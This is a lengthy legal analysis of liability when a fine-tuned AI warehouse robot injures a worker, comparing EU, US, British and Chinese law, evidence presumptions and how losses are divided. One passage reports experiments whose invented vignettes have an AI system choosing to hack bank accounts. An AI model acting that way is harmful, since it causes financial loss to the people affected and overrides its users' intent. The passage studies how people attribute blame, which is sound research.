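The Directive's own test applies only if product safety rules set no threshold. The Machinery Regulation sets one for machines, so who is liable depends on that Regulation's narrower definition. The operator's fine-tuning would probably meet the Directive's test, since it changed how the robot performed and multiplied the contact rate by ten, but that test doesn't apply here.

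The last condition in the European Union's machinery definition is easier to apply to mechanical changes than to fine-tuning. If somebody fits a stronger motor, an engineer can work out whether the machine now needs a new guard. After fine-tuning, the answer depends on how the operator could have made the robot safe again. If the aisle now needed a light curtain connected to the safety controller, the modification was probably substantial. If retraining the model or lowering an existing speed setting would have been enough, no new guard or protective device was needed, and a literal reading suggests that the modification was not substantial. The operator could then have created a serious danger without becoming a manufacturer, because the danger was easy to remove with software.

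The worker has some arguments against the literal reading. The Machinery Regulation expressly covers digital modifications, and its definition of a safety component includes software. A court could therefore treat a program that detects people and stops the arm as a protective device. If the fine-tuned robot needed such a program, and connecting it meant changing the safety controls, the modification would be substantial. Under the Directive's recitals, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can also substantially modify a product, but the recitals do not remove the machinery condition.

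Legal commentary does not settle the point. Jones Day mentions substantial modifications and updates together without applying the machinery definition to either. Januschewsky reports that the law firm E+H gives refurbishing and technical conversion as examples of substantial modification, and infers that a company which rebuilds an open-source project and supplies it to customers should expect to be treated as its manufacturer. None of this commentary covers a company that retrains a robot for its own use. No court has decided the question, since neither the Directive nor the Machinery Regulation applies yet. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the practical effect of Germany's new act to become clear only with the first judgments.

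The same fine-tuning could count as a substantial modification under the AI Act if it stopped a high-risk system from meeting the Act's accuracy or robustness requirements. But most of the Act no longer applies to machinery, and the coming delegated acts are unlikely to change the Machinery Regulation's definition, because they will amend Annex III, not Article 3, where the definition is. A home robot outside the Machinery Regulation might fall under the Directive's broader test if no other safety law sets a threshold. A company that retrained laundry robots could then become a manufacturer more easily than one that retrained warehouse robots, which is hard to justify.

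If the court finds the modification substantial, the operator is strictly liable for the EUR 200,000. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the robot that the fine-tuning did not affect, such as the brakes. A new ten-year period for claims also starts. If the integrator sold the robot in 2027 and the operator substantially modified it in 2030, someone injured by the modified robot could sue the operator until 2040. Within that period, an injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company's identity.

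If the modification was not substantial, the operator is not liable under the Directive, and the integrator will argue that the defect arose after the sale and outside its control. The worker's best reply is that the robot was already defective when the integrator sold it, because an ordinary customer could train away its caution around people and no separate safety function would stop the arm. The integrator should have expected customers to retrain a robot sold as adaptable, so this argument has a fair chance. It would be much weaker if the operator had to break through technical protections to change the weights, and the worker might then have only accident insurance and a negligence claim under national law.

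## Proving defect and causation under the EU rules

Under strict liability, the worker does not have to prove carelessness, but Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive still requires the worker to prove the damage, the robot's defect, and the causal link between them. The injury is easy to prove, but the companies being sued hold most of the evidence on the defect and the causal link on their computers. Article 9 therefore gives the worker a way to obtain it. Article 10 also adds presumptions, which allow a court to treat a defect or a causal link as proven once the worker has proved something easier to establish. A company can rebut a presumption by proving the opposite.

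### Obtaining evidence from the companies

Article 9 applies only once the worker has sued. The worker must then present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, which takes much less than proving it. Medical records, the operator's accident report and a colleague's statement that the arm never slowed down should be enough. The company must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A court might refuse a request for every file about the base model but grant one for the prompt, the last minute of controller data and the history of the speed setting.

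The defendant may also have to create documents by compiling or classifying material it already has, according to the Directive's recitals, which Lexaris reproduces. The court can require evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so the integrator might have to turn a raw controller log into a readable timeline. Running 200 replays seems to go beyond compiling, because it produces new evidence. The worker's expert would probably have to run them using the disclosed material.

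If the base model is hosted, the integrator can't disclose the model's weights because it doesn't have them. The European Union left disclosure by third parties to national law, so the worker has a reason to sue the developer and the fine-tuner as well, even if the integrator could easily pay the whole EUR 200,000. But the worker may owe more legal costs if those extra claims fail. The operator's prompt log is also hard to obtain, because the operator is not normally a defendant under the Directive.

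Developers will object that their weights are trade secrets. The court must take this into account, but secrecy alone does not block disclosure. The court can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing, or allow only redacted copies. Redaction works for a test report but would make a file of weights useless, which is another reason to have a neutral expert test the model on the developer's machines.

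Companies can ask for evidence too, if they show they need it for their defence. For example, the integrator might request the worker's phone records to find out whether the worker was looking at a screen when the arm approached.

The main weakness of Article 9 is that the robot may record over evidence, such as its camera frames, before a lawsuit begins. The article contains no power to make a company preserve evidence, and whether the worker can demand any before suing depends on national law.

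### When a court presumes a defect or a causal link

| What the worker shows | What the court presumes | How a company could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Prove from other evidence that the robot was safe |
| The robot breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries | Defect | Prove that the robot provided the required safety in another way |
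| An obvious malfunction caused the injury in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | Prove that the movement came from tampering that no robot could be expected to resist |
| The robot is defective and the injury is typical of that defect | Causal link | Prove that the injury would have happened anyway |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Show that proof is not so difficult, or disprove the presumed fact |

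**Failure to disclose.** Under the Directive, a court would presume a car defective if its manufacturer failed to disclose a file like the crash recording in the Florida case against Tesla. A manufacturer that has lost the file can argue that the file is no longer at its disposal.

A robot sold without the recording equipment the law requires also counts as breaching a mandatory safety rule, according to the recitals. It is less clear whether this covers a robot whose recorder worked until somebody erased the log. A robot sold between 9 December 2026 and 19 January 2027 falls under the new liability rules but not the Machinery Regulation's logging duties, which start on 20 January.

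The more useful rule in the running case is the Machinery Regulation's requirement to protect people from moving parts. Investigators could establish a breach if the integrator's risk assessment ignored the higher speed limit and tests showed that the arm could not stop within the distance at which it detects people. Failing to meet a voluntary standard would not be enough by itself. In February 2026, Chambers included the AI Act's requirements among the rules whose breach creates a presumption, but the Omnibus has since taken most machinery out of the Act. Unsuitable training data will therefore not count as such a breach until the Commission adds equivalent requirements to machinery law, and then only if the robot's AI is high-risk.

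The recitals cite a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. A robot arm that kept moving after somebody pressed the emergency stop, or exceeded its own speed limit, would be similar. The running case is less clear, because the arm obeyed both its speed limit and the operator's order. The worker could argue that hitting a person in plain view is a malfunction whatever the software was doing. This argument is good if the camera frames show the worker standing in the aisle for several seconds, but poor if the worker stepped out from behind a shelf just before the blow.

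**Typical injury.** If the court finds the robot defective because it did not slow down or stop near people, a blow to a worker's arm is plainly typical of that defect. The recitals tell courts to rely mainly on similar cases. Few of these will involve foundation models, but injuries from older industrial robots should be similar enough. The link between defect and injury is weaker if the court has presumed a defect only because the robot lacked a recorder, since the lack of a recorder does not cause a robot to hit someone.

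To rebut the causal link, the integrator would have to show that the arm would have struck the worker anyway. The replays with the old speed limit would probably be evidence against that.

### What "likely" means for a worker who cannot inspect the weights

The last presumption in the table matters most for learned models. The recitals name machine learning as a complex technology and give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove a causal link. The worker has to argue that proof is excessively difficult but does not have to prove that it is, or explain how the model works.

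The worker must also show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. This is meant to be easier than meeting the usual standard of proof, which, according to the recitals, is often a high degree of probability. The Directive sets no percentage. If "likely" means more likely than not, it will help claimants in countries whose courts normally demand near-certainty, but it will add little in Ireland, where "more likely than not" is already the ordinary civil standard.

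An expert without the weights could still put a dummy in the robot's path and compare the contact rates at the raised and the old speed limits. Suppose the results match the replays, with contact in 30% of runs at the raised limit and 3% at the old one. The integrator might argue that a 30% chance is far from likely. But 30% is the chance that a collision occurs, and here one has already occurred. The worker needs to know what proportion of the collisions at the raised limit would not have happened at the old one. Assuming that the lower limit causes no new collisions, this is

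(30 − 3)/30 = 90%.

With 200 runs at each limit, the 95% interval is about 77% to 96%. If the trials resemble the accident closely enough, the causal link is "likely" under any reasonable reading of the term. The trials can be run without access to the model's weights.

### Why the companies still need to know which layer failed

The worker can win against the integrator without identifying the faulty layer, because the integrator is responsible for the whole robot. The layer matters if the integrator is insolvent and the worker has to claim from a component maker instead. The presumptions could help, but the fine-tuner would still object that replacing its work alone did not prevent the harm. The Directive does not define causation for such cases, so the result may depend on how national courts treat two causes that were each sufficient to produce the harm.

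The companies still need to know which part was defective. An integrator that has paid the worker will want to recover money from a supplier, and a judgment based on a presumption may not settle the question. Article 9 defines a claimant as a person claiming compensation for damage caused by a defective product. The integrator probably does not fit this definition, so it would need to prove the supplier's role under national law or their contract. It also needs to know what to correct in the other robots it has sold.

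### Fault claims and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The worker normally has only a fault-based claim against the operator, if national accident-insurance law allows one. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) explain in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that such a claim requires a duty of care and a breach of that duty that causes harm. They add that liability can be hard to establish when many companies have contributed to a technology and nobody has a complete overview of who did what.

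In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier to prove. It would have left the definition of fault to other laws. Before suing, a person could have asked a court to order a provider or operator to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if it had already refused a request to do so. Courts could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence. If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

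The second tool was a presumed causal link between a company's fault and what the AI system did. The claimant would have had to show that:

- the company breached a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output
- the output led to the damage.

Suppose the integrator's manual had told the operator to let the robot pause whenever people were in the aisle. The order to clear the aisle "without pausing" would then look like a breach, and a court could have presumed that the wording affected the arm's movement. The operator would have pointed out that changing the prompt alone made no difference. But the proposal's main example of a rebuttal was showing that the fault could not have caused the injury, and the operator would have struggled to show this because the order was enough by itself to keep the arm moving.

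The proposal would still have helped this worker less than its supporters might expect. The warehouse robot's AI is probably not high-risk, so the disclosure rules would not have applied. For AI that is not high-risk, courts would have presumed the causal link only if it was excessively difficult to prove, and good replay evidence might have removed that difficulty. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone criticises such thresholds as vague but considers the proposal an important initiative for victims.

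The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). National governments had been reluctant, and Parliament's internal market committee had called the law premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that it would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is a weak reason for withdrawal because, although the proposal let countries keep rules more favourable to claimants,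 without it nothing brings their rules on fault closer together.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were still divided over new liability rules. Socialists and Greens called for them, while the centre-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, points out that fines under the Act do not compensate victims (Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

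For now, national tort law governs fault claims, according to Baker McKenzie. The worker has to prove to the national standard that the operator was at fault and that this caused the harm, with whatever disclosure national procedure allows. The same order to clear the aisle could therefore lead to compensation in one country and not in another. National law would also matter if the integrator escaped strict liability because nobody could have discovered the defect.

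### The burden on manufacturers

The business law firm Freshfields warned in *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that the withdrawn proposal's new rights to information and presumptions could tilt the balance firmly towards claimants. The same objection applies to the Product Liability Directive, which has similar tools and does not require fault. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* lists industrial manufacturing as a sector with significant exposure. A robot maker could reasonably object that it is hard to prove a learned model safe when nobody can fully explain why the robot moves as it does.

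The usual reply is that claimants would otherwise lose for lack of evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) analyses court cases about automated systems and finds that claims often fail before trial. Claimants need evidence to support a request for disclosure, but they can't get that evidence without disclosure. Article 9 does not remove this problem, because claimants must first show that their claim is plausible. Still, a worker with a broken arm and a witness can do this more easily than someone who suspects that an algorithm unfairly refused them a loan.

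The Product Liability Directive does not make manufacturers disprove every claim from the start. The withdrawn proposal also avoided a complete shift in the burden of proof. Businesses warned against one in consultations, and the Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool, according to the Council of the European Union (2024).

For robots, the reply to manufacturers is convincing in most cases, because the integrator decides what the robot records and can collect the evidence for its own defence. It is less convincing for a small integrator that uses a hosted model and has no more access to the weights than the worker does. Article 9 lets a defendant request evidence only from the claimant, so such an integrator should have a contract, in place before any accident, that gives it access to the developer's logs and the right to run tests.

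## Applying the law of the United States, Britain and China

The replays would give the same results if the robot had struck a worker in the United States, Britain or China, but different law would apply. Courts in all three countries mostly apply general rules on carelessness and defective products, which predate foundation models. The countries differ most in how much of the loss a single company can owe and in whether the worker can sue the operator.

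### Negligence and product liability in American states

Each American state has its own tort law, the law on compensation for wrongs such as careless injury. As in European fault claims, a worker who sues for negligence must prove that a company breached a duty of care and so caused the injury. The integrator's obvious breach is raising the robot's speed limit near people.

The worker could also claim that the robot was defectively designed. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, while courts in others ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The old speed limit is close to an ideal alternative design because it already existed and prevented most contacts in the replays. The integrator could reply that a slower robot does less work, but few jurors would find that persuasive.

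A failure-to-warn claim is more dangerous for the model developer. A supplier must warn of foreseeable risks that a reasonable warning would have reduced, although one that sells to a professional buyer can often rely on that buyer to pass the warning on. A developer would have a good defence if it had told the integrator that nobody had trained the model to stop near people.

Component suppliers also have some protection. Under a widely used rule from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, a supplier is liable only if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective. A developer that only supplies a general model is unlikely to be liable for the integration. The fine-tuner is more at risk because it trained the model for this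 particular robot.

It is uncertain whether a model is a product. No US state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so ordinary negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers.

Most states use comparative fault, in which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault and the worker's own percentage reduces the award. In some states the worker can collect the whole award from one defendant, but in others each defendant pays only its own percentage. The difference matters when the employer was partly at fault, because workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays regardless of fault, normally prevents a worker from suing the employer. In Florida, jurors can assign a percentage even to an employer that the worker cannot sue.

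Suppose a Florida jury happened to follow the Shapley shares of 2/3 for the controller and 1/6 each for the fine-tune and the prompt. Of the EUR 200,000, the worker could collect about EUR 133,000 from the integrator and EUR 33,000 from the fine-tuner. The worker could not recover the operator's EUR 33,000 in court and would receive only workers' compensation benefits from the operator's side. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the integrator would have owed the whole sum.

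### The case for suing developers in negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers of foundation models, though many legal scholars want stricter rules for AI. Part of the argument is that negligence depends on what a company did, so it covers a developer that gives its weights away, fails to protect them from theft, or hurts someone while using a model internally. Product liability often doesn't cover these cases, because it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution.

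Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability ignores benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer 5 million dollars and benefit other people by 20 million, but would cause 8 million dollars of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose 3 million by releasing the model and so would withhold it, although society would have gained 17 million. Under negligence, a court can count everyone's benefits when it decides what was reasonable, so the developer could release the model without paying for the unavoidable harm.

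This argument is weaker for robots than for a free chatbot. A warehouse pays for the work its robots do, so the developer can usually build the cost of injuries into its price. The 8 million dollars of harm would also fall on people like the worker, who may gain little from the model. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining injuries however many copies it sells, so the rule does little to limit the number of dangerous robots.

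Ramakrishnan is wary of product liability partly because it directs jurors' attention to the finished product and consumers' expectations. A developer's worst mistake may be in how it tested or released a model, and the worker never bought the model. Developers could instead be held liable for their models as employers are for their employees, but courts would then have to decide what counts as carelessness by a model.

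Existing negligence law has gaps too, as Ramakrishnan accepts. It rarely compensates purely financial or emotional harm, though this doesn't affect a claim by a worker with an injured arm. Proving what the developer did wrong is a more serious problem, because the cost of gathering evidence may deter the worker from suing or force a low settlement.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A worker who showed that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of the developer's carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

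The possible tests for a malfunction lead to different results in the warehouse case. Under one test, behaviour is a malfunction if it would be an intentional wrong or a crime when done by a human. A human who hit a colleague while hurrying would probably be careless, which is not enough. Another test is whether the behaviour departed from what the developer intended. This developer never intended the model to stop near people, although Ramakrishnan would also count intentions that a developer was negligent not to have. The worker's best argument is that society clearly expects a robot to stop before it hits someone.

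But society expects this of the whole robot, and a blow from the arm does not show that the base model was at fault rather than the controller. The doctrine suits a chatbot better because one company often controls most of its layers. For a robot, courts should ask for some evidence about the particular layer, such as the crossed training, before letting jurors infer that its supplier was careless.

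Ramakrishnan raises the most troubling objection, which applies to tort liability in general. Liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If the developer in the running case had tested its model with people in the aisle, the worker's lawyers could use the results to prove that it knew of the danger. The problem may be worse under negligence than under strict liability, where the developer would owe compensation whether or not it had known. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough and that public bodies or independent experts must check, before anyone is hurt, how developers investigate risks.

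### How a Florida jury divided the fault

In the 2025 Autopilot verdict, the jury put 67% of the fault on the distracted driver, George McGee, and 33% on Tesla. McGee had gone through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury decided that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped to enable his inattention, as Autoblog reports in *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. A manufacturer can therefore be liable even when the user admits fault.

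The jury awarded $19.5 million to the estate of Benavides Leon and $23.1 million to Angulo, the injured survivor. These sums are Tesla's 33% share of a total loss of about $129 million (42.6/0.33). McGee had settled with both families separately. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages and did not reduce this sum to match Tesla's share of fault. Tesla therefore faced $242.6 million in damages, nearly twice the total loss. It had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

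Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla filed a motion for a new trial, arguing that the verdict contradicted basic Florida tort law and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation, according to 快科技. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems had failed in a Senate committee in March.

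Juries rarely divide fault in such cases because Tesla usually settles before trial. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had already found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). A robot company that advertises its model as safe around people could face a similar claim.

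### How people judge an AI, its user and its developer

Jurors' percentages partly reflect their intuitions about what caused the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments that tested these intuitions in British and American participants. Participants read an invented story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI system from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each of them.

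In one experiment, more than 50 people read each of three versions of the story. Their average ratings for causation were:

| Version of the story | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack accounts | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The user's rating was much higher when the user had specified the method. In the running case, the integrator would therefore have reason to stress the words "without pausing", while the operator would stress that it left every movement of the arm to the model.

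Participants also gave humans higher causal ratings than AI systems that did the same thing. When the AI only asked for money and a human decided to hack the accounts, they rated the human about 92, compared with 79.5 for the AI in the same role.

Another experiment, with a final sample of 159 people, added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not run the tests, and the user had left the system unsupervised. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions, with no significant difference. If jurors think the same way, a developer gains little by avoiding tests, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but had little effect on those of the AI.

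Describing the AI as two components had a similar effect. When Carro and Lagnado split it into a language model and a tool that carried out the model's plan, the user's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0. The drop is large, although the two ratings came from separate groups that also differed in average age.

A jury's percentages have to add up to 100, but these ratings do not. If they are rescaled to total 100, the user's share falls from 39% (50.9 out of 130.4) to 15% (25.0 out of 172.1) when the AI is split into two components. Real jurors may not divide fault this way, but an operator's lawyer would still have good reason to describe every layer of the robot separately, while the integrator's lawyer would want to describe one machine that followed an order.

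Jurors also cannot make an AI pay, so any responsibility they attribute to it has to go to one of the companies. The experiments do not show which company they would choose. A judge could reduce this problem by asking jurors only about each company's conduct. A 2025 California law that Ramakrishnan cites already prevents defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence to civil liability.

The results are only a loose guide for lawyers. In most of the stories the AI or the user deliberately broke the law, while the warehouse robot hit someone by accident. The participants also answered without hearing witnesses, a judge's instructions or one another's arguments.

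### Robot claims and federal bills in 2026

American courts are beginning to receive claims about robots other than cars. A woman in Arizona has sued a food-delivery robot company, alleging that a robot repeatedly struck and injured her (Cortright, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, 2026). A man in New Jersey said he planned to sue Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company, alleging that a robot hit him while he was cycling.

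Ramakrishnan describes two proposed federal laws that could change the rules for AI developers. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under product-liability principles, so the worker would have less need to argue about whether software is a product. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, would enforce this duty by making rules. The duty would do little for the worker, who was not using the model and needs compensation. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

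### Autonomy and liability in English law

Judges in England and Wales decide almost all injury claims without a jury and have heard few cases about AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has therefore published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. Courts do not have to follow it, but lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be highly influential.

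The Taskforce considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen acts of that kind. Much would depend on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have. The less a human decides, the more likely the developer is to be liable. This makes sense because an AI is not a legal person, so a court has to look for a human decision. The decision to build or release a highly autonomous system may be the only important one left.

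In the warehouse, the operator chose the aisle and told the robot not to pause, but the model determined each movement. A blow to someone nearby is plainly foreseeable. It is less clear who counts as the developer when several companies worked on the robot. The integrator seems the best candidate, since it decided how fast the robot could move near people without human approval. The base-model developer could argue that it expected the integrator to test the finished robot. English courts have long considered whether a supplier could expect someone else to examine a product before use.

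The Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for deliberate misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it, but didn't. The more general the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. A developer of a general robot model would therefore have some protection if a customer ordered a robot to attack someone, but much less if the robot hit someone while doing ordinary work, as in the running case.

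The court can reduce the damages if the worker was partly to blame, but the Taskforce, quoted by Pinsent Masons, says this defence can never remove liability completely. The defence concerns the injured person's own fault, so the operator's order would not reduce the worker's award.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict product liability in Britain. Under the Act, the robot is a product and the integrator is its producer, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied separately. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of product liability in 2025, partly because of digital products and AI. Until Parliament changes the Act, a claim against the developer or fine-tuner would probably rest mainly on negligence.

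Unlike most American workers, the British worker can also sue the employer. The Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 treats the employer as negligent too if a defect in work equipment injures an employee and a third party was at least partly at fault for the defect. The worker does not have to identify the third party. The operator could therefore owe the whole EUR 200,000 because of the raised speed limit, even if its own order had been harmless. Employers must normally carry insurance for such claims, so this may be the worker's easiest route to compensation.

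### Maker, seller and user in Chinese law

Under China's Civil Code, a person injured by a defective product can claim from either its maker or its seller. Whichever pays can recover the money from the other if the other was responsible for the defect. The Product Quality Law treats a product as defective if it is unreasonably dangerous or fails to meet a national or industry safety standard. A company that merely uses a robot is normally liable only if it is at fault.

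The Supreme People's Court added guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026 (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). The guidance makes fault the general rule where no law provides for stricter liability. To judge fault, courts should consider how autonomous and transparent the AI was, what its developer did and could have done to prevent harm, and how well the user could foresee and control the outcome. They should also distinguish general from specialised models and open from closed ones, because developers' control over them differs.

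Physical AI products fall under product liability instead. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang says in 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026) that courts judging whether such a product is defective should consider its purpose, its ability to learn and how far the user controls it. This approach clearly suits a complete robot, but a developer that supplied only model weights could argue that it sold no physical product and should be liable only for fault.

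According to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), the guidance's open-source rule covers free open-source code modules whose functions and safety risks the supplier has publicly explained, and it appears among the rules on intellectual property. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University described it more broadly in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), as exempting open-source AI from liability because its makers cannot control what others do with it. It would be risky for developers of free models to rely on the rule after a robot has injured someone.

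Members of the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, wanted judges to restrain AI companies' pursuit of profit and make those companies take more responsibility for safety, according to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). That aim is hard to reconcile with a general fault rule, which requires the injured person to prove what a developer did wrong.

So far, the reported disputes mostly concern the businesses that use robots. In March 2024, a delivery robot in a Chaozhou restaurant knocked down a running child under four, cutting the child's brow. The restaurant said its staff had repeatedly warned the mother. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it took adequate safety measures, but that the child's guardian had also been careless, and ordered the restaurant to pay 50% of the loss (方, *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, 2026). The reported split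 covered only the restaurant and the guardian, so it gives little guidance on the manufacturer's liability.

Other businesses have paid without a court judgment. In March 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at a shopping centre in Linyi hit a boy with its leg after he crossed a safety line. A worker in the rental trade told 法治日报 that the robot could not stop its routine in time (*机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定*, 2026). The rental company paid all the medical costs even though staff had warned people to stay back. Such a payment does not settle whether a robot performing near children should be designed to be able to stop in the middle of a kick.

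The lawyer Luo Sikai notes in 胡 (2026), *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, that the police issue a finding on each party's responsibility after a traffic accident, but no official body does this for robot accidents. Luo would hold the company operating a robot directly liable for its fault, and the manufacturer liable only if evidence shows a defect. Without an independent investigation, this approach could favour manufacturers because they hold the data.

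The new guidance helps a little. Parties who cannot obtain evidence for objective reasons can ask the court to collect it, and the court can also do so on its own initiative. Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, goes further in Fang's report, proposing rules on keeping accident data and a reasonable adjustment of the burden of proof in highly technical cases. Zhang Li of Southwest University of Political Science and Law wants safety assessments and accident reporting for humanoids in public places. Hangzhou has begun to encourage companies to give each robot a code that links to records of its production, sale and maintenance.

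胡 reports in *机器人出事故谁担责？* (2026) that the Ghanaian internet pioneer Nii Quaynor called for clear lines of responsibility between developers, manufacturers, deployers and software suppliers at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. Quaynor warned against letting responsibility disappear in a complex supply chain or fall on whoever is closest to the robot. At the same event, Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD noted that many humanoids have no emergency-stop button, because a sudden stop could make them fall and reaching for the button could put people in more danger. A court therefore could not treat a missing button as an obvious design defect without considering what the robot would do when it stopped.

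In the running case, the integrator is both maker and seller, so the worker could claim the full EUR 200,000 from it if the robot was defective. Work-injury insurance would normally replace a claim against the operator as employer. If the robot had injured a visitor instead, the operator could also be liable for fault. The Civil Code has a rule for parties who act separately but cause the same damage, which bears directly on the fine-tune and the prompt. If each party's act was enough to cause the whole damage, both owe the full amount. If neither act was enough, each party pays according to its responsibility, or they pay equally if the court cannot determine the shares.

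The visitor would argue that the fine-tuner and the operator are each liable for the full damages, because once the integrator had raised the speed limit, the fast fine-tune and the order not to pause were each enough to cause the harm. The fine-tuner and the operator would answer that neither was enough without the higher limit. The visitor's reading seems fairer, because otherwise each could pay less by pointing to a danger that the other had also helped to create, but the wording of the Code does not settle whether a court should take the higher limit as given.

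## Dividing the cost among the companies

Once the integrator has paid the worker EUR 200,000, it will want some of the money back from the other companies. How much it gets depends on national law and on contracts that the companies signed before the accident.

### Recourse under the Directive and national law

Under Article 14 of the Product Liability Directive, a company that has compensated the injured person can pursue the other companies that the Directive makes liable for the same damage. The Directive contains no formula for the shares and leaves the details to national law. The integrator can use this right against the fine-tuner, and against the developer if the base model was defective. The right does not extend to the operator, which only used the robot. To recover from the operator, the integrator needs a right of contribution under national law, which Articles 12 and 13 leave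 intact.

Countries use different criteria to divide the cost. German courts look mainly at which party predominantly caused the damage, and also weigh fault. French courts generally look at how serious each party's fault was. In England and Wales, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires courts to set a just and equitable share based on each party's responsibility for the damage. German courts divide the cost equally if nothing justifies another division, and French courts do so if nobody was at fault. If the evidence had disappeared and a court split the loss equally between the integrator, the fine-tuner and the operator, each would bear about EUR 66,667, so a company whose true share is small has the most to lose from missing records.

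Suppose a court clears the developer because the developer told buyers that nobody had trained the model to stop near people. The court then sets the internal shares at 50% for the integrator, 30% for the fine-tuner and 20% for the operator. The integrator recovers EUR 60,000 from the fine-tuner and EUR 40,000 from the operator, and bears the remaining EUR 100,000 itself.

These percentages are a legal judgment and need not match any causal score. Under the Shapley shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the integrator would have paid about EUR 133,000. A court might charge the fine-tuner more than its Shapley share because the fine-tuner knew that people would be working in the aisles, and a count of collisions does not reflect that knowledge.

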